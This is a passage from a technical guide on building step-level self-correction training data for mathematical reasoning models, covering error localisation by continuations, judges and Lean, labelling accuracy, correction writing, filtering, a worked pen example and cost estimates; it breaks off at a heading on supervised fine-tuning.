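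Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, 75 times the 200,000 that labelling every step produced with the same amount of computation. Halving alone would explain only a small part of that gain, since it takes four tests instead of 16 to search 16 pieces. Most of the rest presumably comes from storing the continuations. Each stored continuation with a wrong answer is another attempt to search, and it shares a prefix that the algorithm has already tested. The algorithm favours wrong attempts that branch from prefixes with a high success rate, where the model should have been able to avoid the mistake. Choosing these attempts would also suit correction data, because false alarms are least common at such prefixes.

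The search works only if every prefix before the error can lead to a correct answer and no prefix after it can. If one of the 16 continuations after step 48 repairs a mistake made at step 41, the search treats the first 48 steps as sound and looks for the error only among the last 16. The resulting record would keep the real error in its "correct" prefix and correct some later step, perhaps one with nothing wrong except its starting value. Conversely, if the first 32 steps are correct but all 16 continuations after step 32 fail by chance, the search identifies one of those correct steps as the error.

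Luo and colleagues state this assumption. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they drop questions that are too hard or too easy for the model. They acknowledge that the remaining labels are noisy.

However, binary search can be more accurate than a simple scan because it runs fewer tests. In the 64-step example, only the tests after steps 32 and 40 involve correct prefixes. At *p* = 0.1, both succeed about 66% of the time, and the search then finds the error if the model never recovers from it. A scan that stops at the first failed test must pass 40 tests on correct prefixes, which it would almost never do. A full scan can avoid stopping too early by running every test and using all the results. If recovery is rare, a success after step 40 is strong evidence that the first 40 steps are sound, even if earlier tests failed.

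A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, so it seems sensible to run extra continuations after failures. In the example, running another 48 after each failed test would add 192 continuations to the original 96, for a total of 288, which is still far fewer than 1,024.

### Comparing the attempt with a reference solution

Yang and colleagues locate the error without sampling continuations. They give a model the problem, a reference solution and the failed attempt with its steps numbered. The model checks the attempt step by step, identifies the first critical error and, in the same response, proposes a replacement step. In their main experiments, the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the attempt and checks it. It can't solve these problems reliably, but comparing an attempt with a known solution is easier.

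Their prompt defines a critical error as a factual mistake or logical fallacy that invalidates the current line of reasoning and that the model does not correct or dispute later in the attempt. The last condition is important for models that reason at length, since they often make a false statement and then withdraw it. It directs the judge to the first error that the model never repaired, which may come long after the first false statement. That is the right target for a replacement record. For repair records, the errors that the model did repair may be useful too, because they come with a correction in the model's own words.

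In long attempts, the first error often comes late. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, mark the first error in each failed attempt, and they report that more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th line. Another passage in the paper gives the share as over 70%. The attempts average nearly 7,000 tokens.

The pattern is very different in the shorter solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected. These average five to nine steps, and many of the first errors fall within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth on the harder sets. Checking only the opening of a solution would find many errors in this older style but miss most of those in a long attempt. Scanning from the start also takes longer when errors come late, which favours binary search or a judge that reads the whole attempt once.

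The reference solution helps considerably. Yang and colleagues tested the proposed corrections on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times. At least one of 32 continuations succeeded on 80 problems with a reference, compared with 47 without one. This test combines two skills, since a correction can fail if the judge chose the wrong place or wrote a poor step.

A judge can also locate an error correctly but explain it wrongly. Yang and colleagues print a judge's verdict on an attempt at a problem about infinite sequences of whole numbers that never settle into a repeating pattern. The attempt included the false claim that a sequence with only finitely many distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms must eventually repeat, and the judge correctly flagged it. But the judge then stated that the claim holds when the terms take only finitely many values, and described a counterexample that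 meets this condition. Training data could use the location the judge gave, but not its explanation.

A judge that compares a solution with a single reference may also flag a step merely because it departs from that reference, even though many problems have several valid solutions. A weak judge is probably more prone to this, because it can't easily confirm that a different approach works. One safeguard is to sample continuations from the flagged step and discard the case if several succeed by sound reasoning.

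### Human labels and program checks

People can label steps without a model that solves the problem, but the work is slow. The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on solutions to MATH problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced the set. Labellers were told to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the second phase they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route.

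Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, gave their annotators reference solutions, because even annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the right approach. Three experts looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed only 48% of the time, compared with 67% on GSM8K. So even with a reference solution, the position of the first error is often a matter of judgment.

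Checking steps with a program removes that judgment but catches fewer kinds of error. A calculator can check all the arithmetic in a solution, but it would pass "2 × 365 = 730" in the puppy problem because the multiplication is right and the mistake is in choosing 365.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a much stronger program, the proof assistant Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. They had Claude models write each step of a proof twice, in ordinary language and in Lean's formal language. The models saw no feedback from Lean while writing, so their errors were genuine. The first formal step that Lean rejects marks the first wrong step in the ordinary-language proof.

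A formal step can fail even when the mathematics is sound, for example because the model named a theorem incorrectly. A second model call therefore reads Lean's error message, tries once to repair the syntax, and decides whether the failure is mathematical. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the labeling by having Claude Opus 5 read 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs marked "correct", but found no error in 20 of the 47 marked "incorrect".

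In response, they removed every proof whose first failure seemed to come from the formal version, over a third of the incorrect proofs. This only partly solved the problem. In each of the two largest categories of mathematical error, the auditing model considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The audit relies on another model's opinion, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Lean's acceptance of a proof looks much more trustworthy than its rejection. The method also requires a model that can write its reasoning in Lean as it goes, which rules out most ordinary student solutions.

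### Measured accuracy

In the most useful comparison of labelling methods, Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter process reward models, each on step labels from a different source. The first dataset had 860,000 solutions, with each step labelled using eight continuations. The second had the same solutions, labelled by Qwen2.5-72B, a general model acting as a judge. The third was PRM800K, which has about 264,000 samples labelled by humans.

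They then tested each model on ProcessBench, the 3,400 expert-labelled solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected. For each solution, the model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by flagging everything or nothing.

| Source of training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
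|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Continuation labels gave the best result on grade-school problems and by far the worst on Olympiad-level ones. The acceptance rates fit the false-alarm calculation. The model trained on continuation labels accepted 91% of the correct solutions on GSM8K but only 54% on Omni-MATH and 41% on OlympiadBench, and it reported nonexistent errors in the rest. The model trained on the judge's labels accepted about 95% or more on every set.

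But false alarms can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the public Math-Shepherd data, which also uses eight continuations, it accepted 95% of correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors. The same labelling rule can therefore lead to false alarms or missed errors, depending on the solutions and models involved. The comparison is also indirect, because it measures models trained on the labels rather than the labels themselves, and PRM800K covers different solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low score on this benchmark after training on automatic pseudo-labels.

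Combining methods helps. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the 860,000. A model trained on this smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on filtered data, scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge. A drawback is that the remaining examples are probably easier, since the methods seem most likely to disagree on hard problems.

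A strong model can also do the labelling directly. In tests by Zheng and colleagues in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench and its reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Two years later, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured scores of 84.5 to 84.9 for three Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1, and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later test used a different prompt, which asked for a label on every step, so these scores don't show that models have stopped improving. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also reached 83.0 after training on PRM800K, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models from small specialised ones. Because the experts who labelled the benchmark often disagreed, some of the remaining gap to a perfect score may come from debatable labels.

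Finding the exact step still seems harder than noticing that something is wrong. On PRMBench, another collection of solutions with step labels, the same four commercial models correctly identified the first error only 47% to 49% of the time. Because their scores are so close, errors in the labels may again partly explain why they are low. On Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' own benchmark of 200 proofs, all four models mislabelled the same 26, which could reflect a shared weakness or mistakes in the labels.

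Outside mathematics, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching documents, used the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ to label steps. On 50 runs, QwQ's labels agreed with human ones 84% of the time. Its agreement with a frontier model's labels, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. For reasoning steps, the judge had to decide whether the step added useful information, which is vaguer than whether a calculation is right, so the low figure may not apply to mathematical steps.

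Labels can be accurate on average but very poor on the cases that matter most to a builder. Before training, it is worth checking flagged steps by hand, with separate samples from easy and hard problems. Even 100 flagged steps from hard problems give a usable estimate of the false alarm rate there. If 10 of them turn out to be correct, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%.

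## Branching at the error and writing the correction

Once a builder has found the first wrong step, they can keep everything before it. The record still needs a correct step in that position and usually the rest of the solution. The builder can copy the correct step from a reference solution, resample from the same model, show that model a reference solution and ask for one corrected step, or ask a stronger model.

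### Sources of the corrected step

Copying the correction from an existing solution, where possible, avoids having to write one. Yan and colleagues sampled each wrong step after the opening of a correct solution, so they already had the right step, and the remaining steps followed from it unchanged. This works only because the opening is reference text. A student's own attempt may name its quantities differently or take them in another order, so a pasted reference step could refer to things the attempt never mentioned.

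Resampling keeps the text in the student's own style. The builder cuts the attempt just before the wrong step and samples new continuations from the student until one reaches the right answer. If each continuation succeeds with probability *p*, this takes 1/*p* continuations on average, or about 3 at a 30% success rate and 100 at 1%.

On ordinary problems, resampling takes far fewer attempts when the solution is cut before its first error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters write solutions one step at a time, mark the first wrong step in their failed attempts and continue from just before it. Continuations from an error-free prefix reached the right answer two to four times as often as those from a prefix that still contained the first error. Three frontier models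 judged where that error was, and all three agreed only 51% of the time. The ratio may also overstate the benefit, because a model is probably better at finding errors on problems it is close to solving.

When the student almost never solves a problem, resampling is impractical. Yang and colleagues instead have the student compare its attempt with a reference solution and propose a corrected step. The student then continues from that step without the reference. The corrected steps are typically under 200 tokens, so almost all the text in a long attempt remains the student's own. The method needs a reference solution and a model that can follow long instructions.

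*MedEvo* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical questions. It keeps the correct prefix word for word, adds a hint phrased as a cue to recover, and has the same model continue, up to five times. The stored record includes the cue but not the wrong step.

A stronger model can write corrections that are beyond the model being trained. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrong solutions from MathDial, a dataset of mathematics problems and students' mistakes, and asked them to find the first error and write a self-correcting solution from there. The calls cost money, and the resulting text can be less familiar to the model being trained. In English, Llama 3.1 8B had an average loss of 2.7 per token on the self-corrections, compared with 2.3 on MATH solutions, so it assigned each token about a third less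 probability on average. The problems also differed, so the style of the corrections may explain only part of this gap.

### A test on problems the student could not solve

Yang and colleagues compared several of these options on the 334 Omni-MATH problems that their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times. For each problem, they located the first error in a failed attempt and sampled continuations from different starting points.

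| Starting point | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 0.0984% | 40 |
| Correct prefix | 0.0726% | 31 |
| Correct prefix and the original wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Correct prefix and a step the 4B model wrote without a reference | 0.171% | 47 |
| Correct prefix and a step the 4B model wrote with a reference | 1.56% | 80 |
| Correct prefix and a step a 30B model wrote with a reference | 2.87% | 101 |

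Removing the wrong step made almost no difference here. The student seems to have lacked a necessary idea, so it failed again from a correct prefix. The models Samanta and colleagues tested could often solve their problems, which probably explains why a clean prefix helped them so much more.

An earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues falls in between. They used a less severe filter, choosing 235 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed 32 times. The model solved 98 of them when it started over, 120 when it continued from just before an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had located, and 145 when Gemini also wrote the corrected step.

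With a corrected step written without a reference solution, the model solved 47 of the 334 problems, only slightly more than the 40 it solved with a fresh start. The reference solution accounts for most of the improvement, and the 30-billion-parameter model made better use of it. A reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter model solved 73 problems, fewer than the 80 solved by the instruction-following version, because it often ignored the instructions and began solving the problem itself.

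The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears, because the success rates in the table don't match the stated number of samples. Yang and colleagues state that they sampled 32 continuations per problem, or 10,688 in total. If 29 problems had at least one success, the success rate must have been at least 0.27%, almost four times the 0.0713% in the table. The low percentages would fit about 128 continuations per problem, so perhaps the researchers sampled the baselines more heavily. In that case, the problem counts understate the benefit of the corrected steps. If they used 32 throughout, the success rate rose less than sixfold, rather than the 22-fold they report.

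They also compared corrected steps with hints taken from the first third of the reference solution. These early hints can't do much about a mistake 50 steps later. On 176 problems that had gone unsolved in 16 attempts with such hints, 16 new continuations per problem solved 11 with a hint, 18 with a corrected step and 25 with both.

### The flag, the diagnosis and the plan

A repair record needs text that connects the wrong step to the corrected one. Yan and colleagues use a flag ("Sorry, I made a mistake"), a diagnosis and a plan for correcting the error. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* uses an error-detection step, with an optional diagnosis, followed by the corrected step.

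Yan and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write the diagnoses and plans. For each record, they gave it the question, the previous steps, the wrong step and the correct one. They told the model to act as a student reflecting on a mistake and to write a few sentences on why the step was wrong and how to correct it, without answering the question directly. In the puppy problem, the model would get both "2 × 365 = 730 cups" and "2 × 185 = 370 cups" and would only have to explain the difference. That is much easier than finding the mistake, so one short call per record is enough.

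However, someone who already has the correct step can write a plan that doesn't lead to it. In the puppy problem, for example, the trained model's muddled explanation proposed a variable that the correct calculation after it didn't use. A builder could look for such cases by giving another model the prefix, the wrong step and the plan, then checking whether it reaches the correct step. For Llama-3-8B, adding diagnoses and plans raised the MATH score by less than a point, from 32.3% to 33.1%.

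*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) returns the model to an earlier step and replaces the failed branch with a short summary of why it went wrong. This removes misleading text from the context, but it requires software that edits the solution while the model is writing it.

### The writer knows about the error, but the trained model does not

In all these methods, the writer of the correction knows that the attempt is wrong, and often knows exactly where, but the trained model will have to find the error from the text alone.

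Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict a flag from the text before it. Suppose that 20% of the steps of a certain kind are followed by a flag in the training data, and that the model can't tell the wrong steps from the right ones. It then minimises its training loss by giving the flag a 20% probability after every such step, including the correct ones, so it learns how common flags are without learning which steps need them.

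Samanta and colleagues measured how much it helps to tell a model that its solution is wrong, using models with no special training in correction. When the researchers told the models which solutions had failed, the models located and corrected enough errors to raise accuracy by 20% to 40%. Without that information, a single self-check spoiled 10.9% of the models' right answers and fixed only 6.2% of their wrong ones.

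False alarms also appear in Pan and colleagues' sample outputs from their trained Llama-3-8B. In one, the model correctly works out the cost of three kinds of pastry, writes that the previous step contains a mistake, then adds up the same three figures and gets the right total, $694. In another, it counts DVD sales correctly, writes "let's correct this" and changes nothing. These false alarms did no harm, but a model that tries to correct a sound step could easily introduce an error. Wu and colleagues also show a model flagging a real error and then repeating it.

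The wording of the flag may matter. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of 13 transition phrases, and their trained model reproduces some of them almost word for word. Several are open questions, such as "Is everything correct? Let me double-check." After a phrase like this, the model can still conclude that the step was right, which would contradict "I made a mistake". But if every check in the training data ends in a correction, the model will probably learn to treat both phrases the same way. Some records should therefore contain a check that confirms a correct step.

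The writer also needs a way to report that there is no error. Pan and colleagues tell GPT-4o to return the attempt unchanged if it is correct, and Yang and colleagues tell their model to leave the correction empty. Yan and colleagues give no such option.

A good diagnosis points to evidence the student can see. In the puppy problem, "the 365 days include the first 180" does this because both numbers are in the prefix. Before training, a builder could show the student the prefix and the wrong step several times, each time asking it neutrally to check them. If the student never finds the error, the record is more likely to teach guessing than detection.

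### Repairing the step or starting again

Pan and colleagues use two kinds of correction in LEMMA. They cut each wrong solution after its first wrong step, and GPT-4o then corrects it twice:

- In "Fix & Continue", it sees the reference solution, points out the error, corrects it and carries on from there.
- In "Fresh & Restart", it has no reference solution. It criticises the attempt and then solves the problem by another method.

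GPT-4o also smooths the joins, and Pan and colleagues discard every correction with a wrong final answer.

They argue for starting again because a solution can be correct so far and still be likely to go wrong. One of their examples gives x + y = √3 and x² + y² = 5 and asks for x³ + y³. The quick method is to find xy = −1 by squaring x + y, then use the identity x³ + y³ = (x + y)(x² − xy + y²) to get 6√3. The failed attempt solves for x and y separately and makes its first error in the quadratic formula, writing (√3 + 1)/2 instead of (√3 + √7)/2. Correcting that step leaves the model with two awkward expressions to cube, which a fresh start avoids.

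Training on a mixture of repairs and fresh starts worked better than training on repairs alone. With about 90,000 records in each set, Llama-3-8B scored 38.3% on MATH and 79.2% on GSM8K after training on the mixture, compared with 34.1% and 75.7% after training on repairs alone. But each fresh start also contains a new GPT-4o solution, often by a second method, so the student may have gained from more varied mathematics and learned little about when to abandon an approach. In a partial control, training on 88,600 ordinary GPT-4o solutions gave only 31.8% on MATH. Extra solutions alone therefore don't seem to explain the result, although GPT-4o wasn't asked to vary its methods in that set.

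Repair makes more sense when the prefix is useful, especially if the model has written 50 good steps before the error. On the hardest problems, the prefix may help very little. In the test on 334 problems, the student solved slightly more by starting over (40) than by continuing from the correct prefix (31).

In LEMMA, Pan and colleagues ask GPT-4o to reproduce the attempt up to the error and then smooth the whole text, which may alter the student's wording. It would be better to have a program copy the prefix exactly and the model write only what follows.

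### How soon the repair should come

Most builders put the correction immediately after the wrong step, so that the model learns to stop before the error affects later steps. When Pan and colleagues tested keeping the rest of the failed attempt and putting the correction at the end, accuracy on MATH fell from 38.3% to 22.8%.

The fall may be weaker evidence for early repair than it looks, because much of it may have another cause. Pan and colleagues describe no loss mask, so their model was presumably also trained to write long stretches of wrong reasoning. Yan and colleagues did mask the wrong text, and their scores on MATH were nearly equal whether the repair came at the wrong step or after the whole solution.

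Chen and colleagues tested timing more loosely, cutting failed attempts at a fixed fraction of their length without finding the error. Cutting at three quarters instead of half raised the score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, left one other benchmark unchanged, and lowered the remaining five by 0.7 to 2.7 points. They suggest that a late cut often leaves the model with reasoning too flawed to rescue. A late cut also leaves less text to train on.

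Some errors are hard to notice until they produce an odd result. In another sample output from Pan and colleagues, two people's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The model wrongly writes the younger age as 7/18 of the older one. It pauses almost at once to examine the equation, but copies it unchanged and continues. Several lines later it gets an age of 116.8, notes that the ages should be whole numbers, sets up the ratio again and finds the right answer. The early pause comes where the model's training data would have put it, but at that point nothing shows that the equation is wrong.

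None of these experiments varies only the delay between an error and its repair. Still, it seems reasonable to repair arithmetic slips at once, since the student can recalculate them, and to delay some repairs of misread questions or bad equations until the first visible symptom. A delayed repair should name the step it returns to, because the steps in between may depend on that step.

A builder can collect both kinds of correction from a single attempt. When Yang and colleagues used Gemini to write corrections, they asked it to list every place where a new step could help, either before the error to avoid it or after it to dispute it and recover.

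### Which corrections to keep

The usual test of a correction is whether it leads to the right answer. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from each correction and kept the correction if at least one succeeded. Of 4,048 corrections, 1,076 passed, and on average about 16% of the continuations from the passing corrections succeeded. Filtering takes far more computing than writing the corrections because it needs almost 130,000 continuations. On a separate set of 235 problems, filtering raised the number that the fine-tuned model could solve from 196 to 202.

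A useless correction can pass the filter by luck. Without any corrected step, the student solved 31 of the 334 hard problems from the correct prefix, so up to about 9% of useless corrections might pass on problems like these. The filter is much weaker on easier problems. If the student already succeeds 5% of the time from the prefix, a useless correction has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. It is better to keep a correction on these easier problems only if it clearly raises the success rate.

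How much a correct final answer proves also depends on whether the model that wrote the continuation saw the reference solution. In Yang and colleagues' method, the student model continues without seeing it, so a correct answer is evidence that the corrected step helped. In "Fix & Continue", GPT-4o sees the reference and could reach the correct answer by copying it. Checking the final answer is a more meaningful test of "Fresh & Restart", where GPT-4o has no reference to copy.

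Corrections can also give too much away. Yang and colleagues tell the model not to reveal the exact answer and have it check its draft for the answer. They discard the few corrections that still contain it. But the self-check also requires the correction to include every key insight the problem needs, so a correction can come very close to the answer and still pass.

In one problem about infinite sequences, the corrected step nearly gives away the answer. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms, and the answer is 2,026. The corrected step mentions a sequence with exactly *k* + 1 distinct blocks of length *k*, which gives 2,026 when *k* is 2,025. The model's self-check passed this step because the number 2,026 does not appear in it, and a text search would pass it for the same reason. Training on the step may teach the student a useful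 fact, but it doesn't show how to reach that fact from the failed attempt. A stricter filter would give the student the problem, the prefix and the corrected step, without the reference, and ask it to justify the step.

Simple text checks catch other faults. Pan and colleagues tell GPT-4o not to mention the previous attempt or the reference solution, and a search for those phrases will find any violations. A program can also discard records in which the wrong and corrected steps give the same result. Such a record contains an apology with nothing to correct, like the one in the pastry problem.

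## A worked example: from one problem to three training records

This example uses a problem small enough to follow through every stage. The problem and all its sampling counts are invented. A workshop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. It gives away 15 pens and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does it fill? The reference solution has three steps: 12 × 8 = 96 pens, 96 − 15 = 81 pens left, and 81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags.

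### Three candidates for the second step

The builder gives the student the problem and the first step, samples four candidates for the second step, and samples 16 continuations from each candidate. Two of the four candidates are the same subtraction in different words, which leaves three distinct steps.

| Candidate second step | Continuations that reach 9 | Label from continuations | True status |
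|---|---|---|---|
| 96 + 15 = 111 pens are left | 0 of 16 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 96 − 15 = 81 pens are left | 15 of 16 | Correct | Correct |
| 96 pens are 10 bags and 6 pens over | 0 of 16 | Wrong | Correct |

After the addition, the student divides 111 by 9 and answers 12 bags every time. The bagging step, however, is correct, since 10 × 9 + 6 = 96. It can also lead to the right answer, because the 15 pens given away can be the 6 loose ones and the 9 in one bag, which leaves 9 bags. But this is an unusual way to solve the problem, and the student does poorly with it. A typical mistake is to remove two full bags to cover the 15 pens and answer 8.

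Two published refinements of the labelling rule would not help here. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that labels placing the error too early were concentrated in problems the model rarely solves, so it labels attempts only at problems the model often solves. The pen problem would pass that filter, because the student usually gets it right by subtracting first.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, use a relative measure. Roughly, they divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the problem alone, and count the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. This catches errors that the model occasionally repairs. However, the ratio is zero for both the bagging step and the addition. Sun and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in human-labelled data, where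 some correct steps seemed to disrupt the continuations because their reasoning was unconventional.

### Checking the labels against the reference solution

The builder now gives a judge model the problem, the reference solution, the first step and each of the two flagged candidates. The addition is easy to confirm as an error because the workshop gives pens away in the problem, and the reference solution subtracts them.

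The bagging step doesn't appear in the reference solution, so a judge that only looked for differences would flag it too. The judge's instructions should state that a different valid route is not an error. The judge must then check the step on its merits, starting with the arithmetic. It can also try to reach the known answer from the step. One valid solution that relies on the bagging step is enough to clear it, even if the student has failed 16 times.

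The builder keeps the addition on the list of errors, because the judge and the continuations agree on it, and removes the bagging step. This applies the consensus filter of Zhang and colleagues to single steps. The bagging step may still be useful in a record where the model checks a correct step and confirms it.

Without the judge, the bagging step would probably have reached the training set, along with an invented explanation of what was wrong with it.

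### The three records

The addition can supply all three kinds of training record. The table below has a column for each record, showing which rows of text it contains, in order from top to bottom.

| Text | Repair record | Replacement record | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workshop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. It gives away 15 pens and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does it fill? | Context | Context | Context |
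| 12 × 8 = 96, so the workshop has 96 pens. | Trained | Trained | Context |
| It gives away 15 pens, so 96 + 15 = 111 pens are left. | Masked | Not used | Context |
| There is a mistake in the last step. | Trained | Not used | Trained, preferred |
| Giving pens away can't leave more than 96, so I should subtract the 15. | Trained | Not used | Trained, preferred (optional) |
| 96 − 15 = 81, so 81 pens are left. | Trained | Trained | Trained, preferred |
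| 81 ÷ 9 = 9, so the workshop fills 9 bags. | Trained | Not used | Not used |
| 111 ÷ 9 = 12 with 3 over, so the workshop fills 12 bags. | Not used | Not used | Trained, rejected |

The model does not train on "context", which is its input, or on "masked" text, which is part of the solution. Fine-tuning software usually trains on everything after the problem, so the builder has to mark the wrong step as an exception.

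The repair record follows the layout of Yan and colleagues, who mask only the wrong step. Its diagnosis relies on the numbers 96 and 111, which the student can see.

The replacement record stops at the corrected step, as in Yang and colleagues' method. Their method would take the first step from the student's own failed attempt, whereas next-step sampling takes it from the reference solution. The builder should leave out the end-of-solution marker, or the model may learn to stop at 81 pens.

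The preference pair uses the format of *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*. The simplest version needs no extra model call, because a program can join a stock phrase such as "There is a mistake" to the correct step. The rejected step is already available, since all 16 failed continuations from the addition contain something like it.

A pair of this kind needs a step after the error. If the student had made the error in the last step, with "81 ÷ 9 = 8 bags", there would be no next step to reject. This may be one reason why Lai and colleagues' 10,000 examples yielded only 8,416 pairs. Their own format avoids this problem by ending the context before the error, with "96 − 15 = 81" as the preferred text and "96 + 15 = 111" as the rejected text. That pair trains the model to avoid the mistake, but not to repair it.

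### What the records cost

Next-step sampling with four candidates at each of three positions, and 16 continuations from each candidate, takes 3 × 4 × 16 = 192 continuations for the pen problem. The builder can reduce this by stopping at the first success, since one success is enough to label a step correct. At the second step, the addition and the bagging step would still need 16 continuations each, but the two subtractions would need only about one each, so the total for that step would fall from 64 to about 34. However, the builder would no longer learn the success rates, which help identify doubtful steps.

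Alternatively, the builder can start from a complete failed attempt and have a judge locate the error and write the correction in one call. The builder then tests the correction with continuations (Yang and colleagues use 32).

To compare the two methods at scale, suppose we have 10,000 competition problems and still sample three positions in each. Sun and colleagues' measurements work out to between 320 and 390 tokens per continuation, so 350 is reasonable. They also found that most steps were 25 to 50 tokens long, so assume 40. Also assume that a full attempt takes 400 tokens, half of all attempts fail, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens per call.

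| Work for 10,000 problems | Next-step sampling | Judge and test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or attempts sampled | 120,000 steps (4.8 million tokens) | 20,000 attempts (8 million tokens) |
| Judge calls | Not included | 10,000 calls (10 million tokens) |
| Continuations | 1,920,000 (672 million tokens) | 320,000 (112 million tokens) |
| Total generated | About 677 million tokens | 130 million tokens |

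The judge method generates about a fifth as much text as next-step sampling. Checking the flagged steps and writing diagnoses would add a little to next-step sampling's total. In both methods, almost all the text is in the continuations, so the number of tests affects the total much more than the length of the judge's answer does. With 8 tests per correction instead of 32, the judge method would need only 46 million tokens.

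The difference per finished record may be much smaller. Yan and colleagues obtained 532,000 records from 395,000 solutions, or about 1.35 per solution. At that rate, next-step sampling would use about 50,000 tokens per record. The judge method produces at most one record per failed attempt, and some corrections fail the test. If only 27% passed, as in Yang and colleagues' data, it would use about 49,000 tokens per record. But Yang and colleagues used problems that the student had failed at least 64 times. On problems that the student solves half the time, far more corrections should pass, and the judge method should use clearly fewer tokens per record than next-step sampling.

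A builder without a reliable judge can search for the error in each failed attempt with continuations. Sun and colleagues measured three ways of doing this on the same 800 failed solutions, which averaged about 10 steps:

| Search method | Steps tested | Continuations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
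| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive version starts earlier in the solution on hard problems and later on easy ones. It also varies the number of continuations per test between 16 and 72, whereas the other two methods always use 48. It tested 3% fewer steps than ordinary binary search but used 47% fewer continuations, so nearly all the saving came from running fewer continuations on tests where fewer were enough. For 10,000 failed attempts, the adaptive search would use about 340 million tokens, and each error would still need a correction.

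All these figures assume fairly short solutions. With attempts of 7,000 tokens, like those of Yang and colleagues, and continuations averaging 3,500, the totals for next-step sampling and the judge method would both grow about tenfold. Three positions would also cover very little of such a long attempt. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the testing with an RL method in which a second model corrects the student's work while the student is still writing. The second model reviews the work after every 512 tokens of mathematics, up to four times, and inserts corrections of at most 64 tokens. The student then continues, and its final answer is the only test of the corrections. This takes far less compute than running 32 continuations, but a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a particular correction was good.

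Token counts also don't account for the size of the model that generates the tokens. A large commercial judge could cost more than a small model's continuations even if it generates far fewer tokens. Ding and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to build a set of 101,000 labelled solutions in about 174 GPU-hours. To save work, they labelled steps only in solutions with wrong answers, because eight continuations per step would mean 80 for a ten-step solution.

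### Inspecting a finished record by hand

Yan and colleagues list the quality of their diagnoses among the things they have yet to examine, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the text before it makes sense. Before training, it is worth reading a sample of records with these questions in mind:

1. **Is the flagged step really wrong?** Work it out from the problem and the earlier steps before reading the diagnosis. The bagging step would fail this check.
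2. **Is it the first error?** Check every earlier step. In a replacement record, also check that the corrected step comes no later than the error it is meant to prevent. Yang and colleagues have their model check this too.
3. **Could the student have noticed the error?** The diagnosis should identify the actual mistake and rely only on the problem and the text so far. It should not mention a reference solution or reveal the final answer.
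4. **Does the corrected step follow from the diagnosis?** In the puppy problem, it didn't.
5. **Does the rest of the solution use the corrected value?** A later line that still uses 111 pens would teach the model to ignore its own correction.
6. **Is the loss mask in the right place?** Display the trained and masked tokens in different colours. In a repair record, the mask should cover the whole wrong step and stop before the flag. If it also covers the flag, the model gets no training in noticing the error.
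7. **Do both halves of a preference pair continue the same text?** The rejected half should carry the error forward. If it happens to contain a correction of its own, training will discourage the behaviour that the pair is meant to teach.

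## Supervised fine-tuning: what to mask, what to mix and when to train

SFT is the simplest way to train on finished records. The builder has to decide which tokens the model should learn to produce, how many ordinary solutions to add, and how much of the model to change.

### The masked loss

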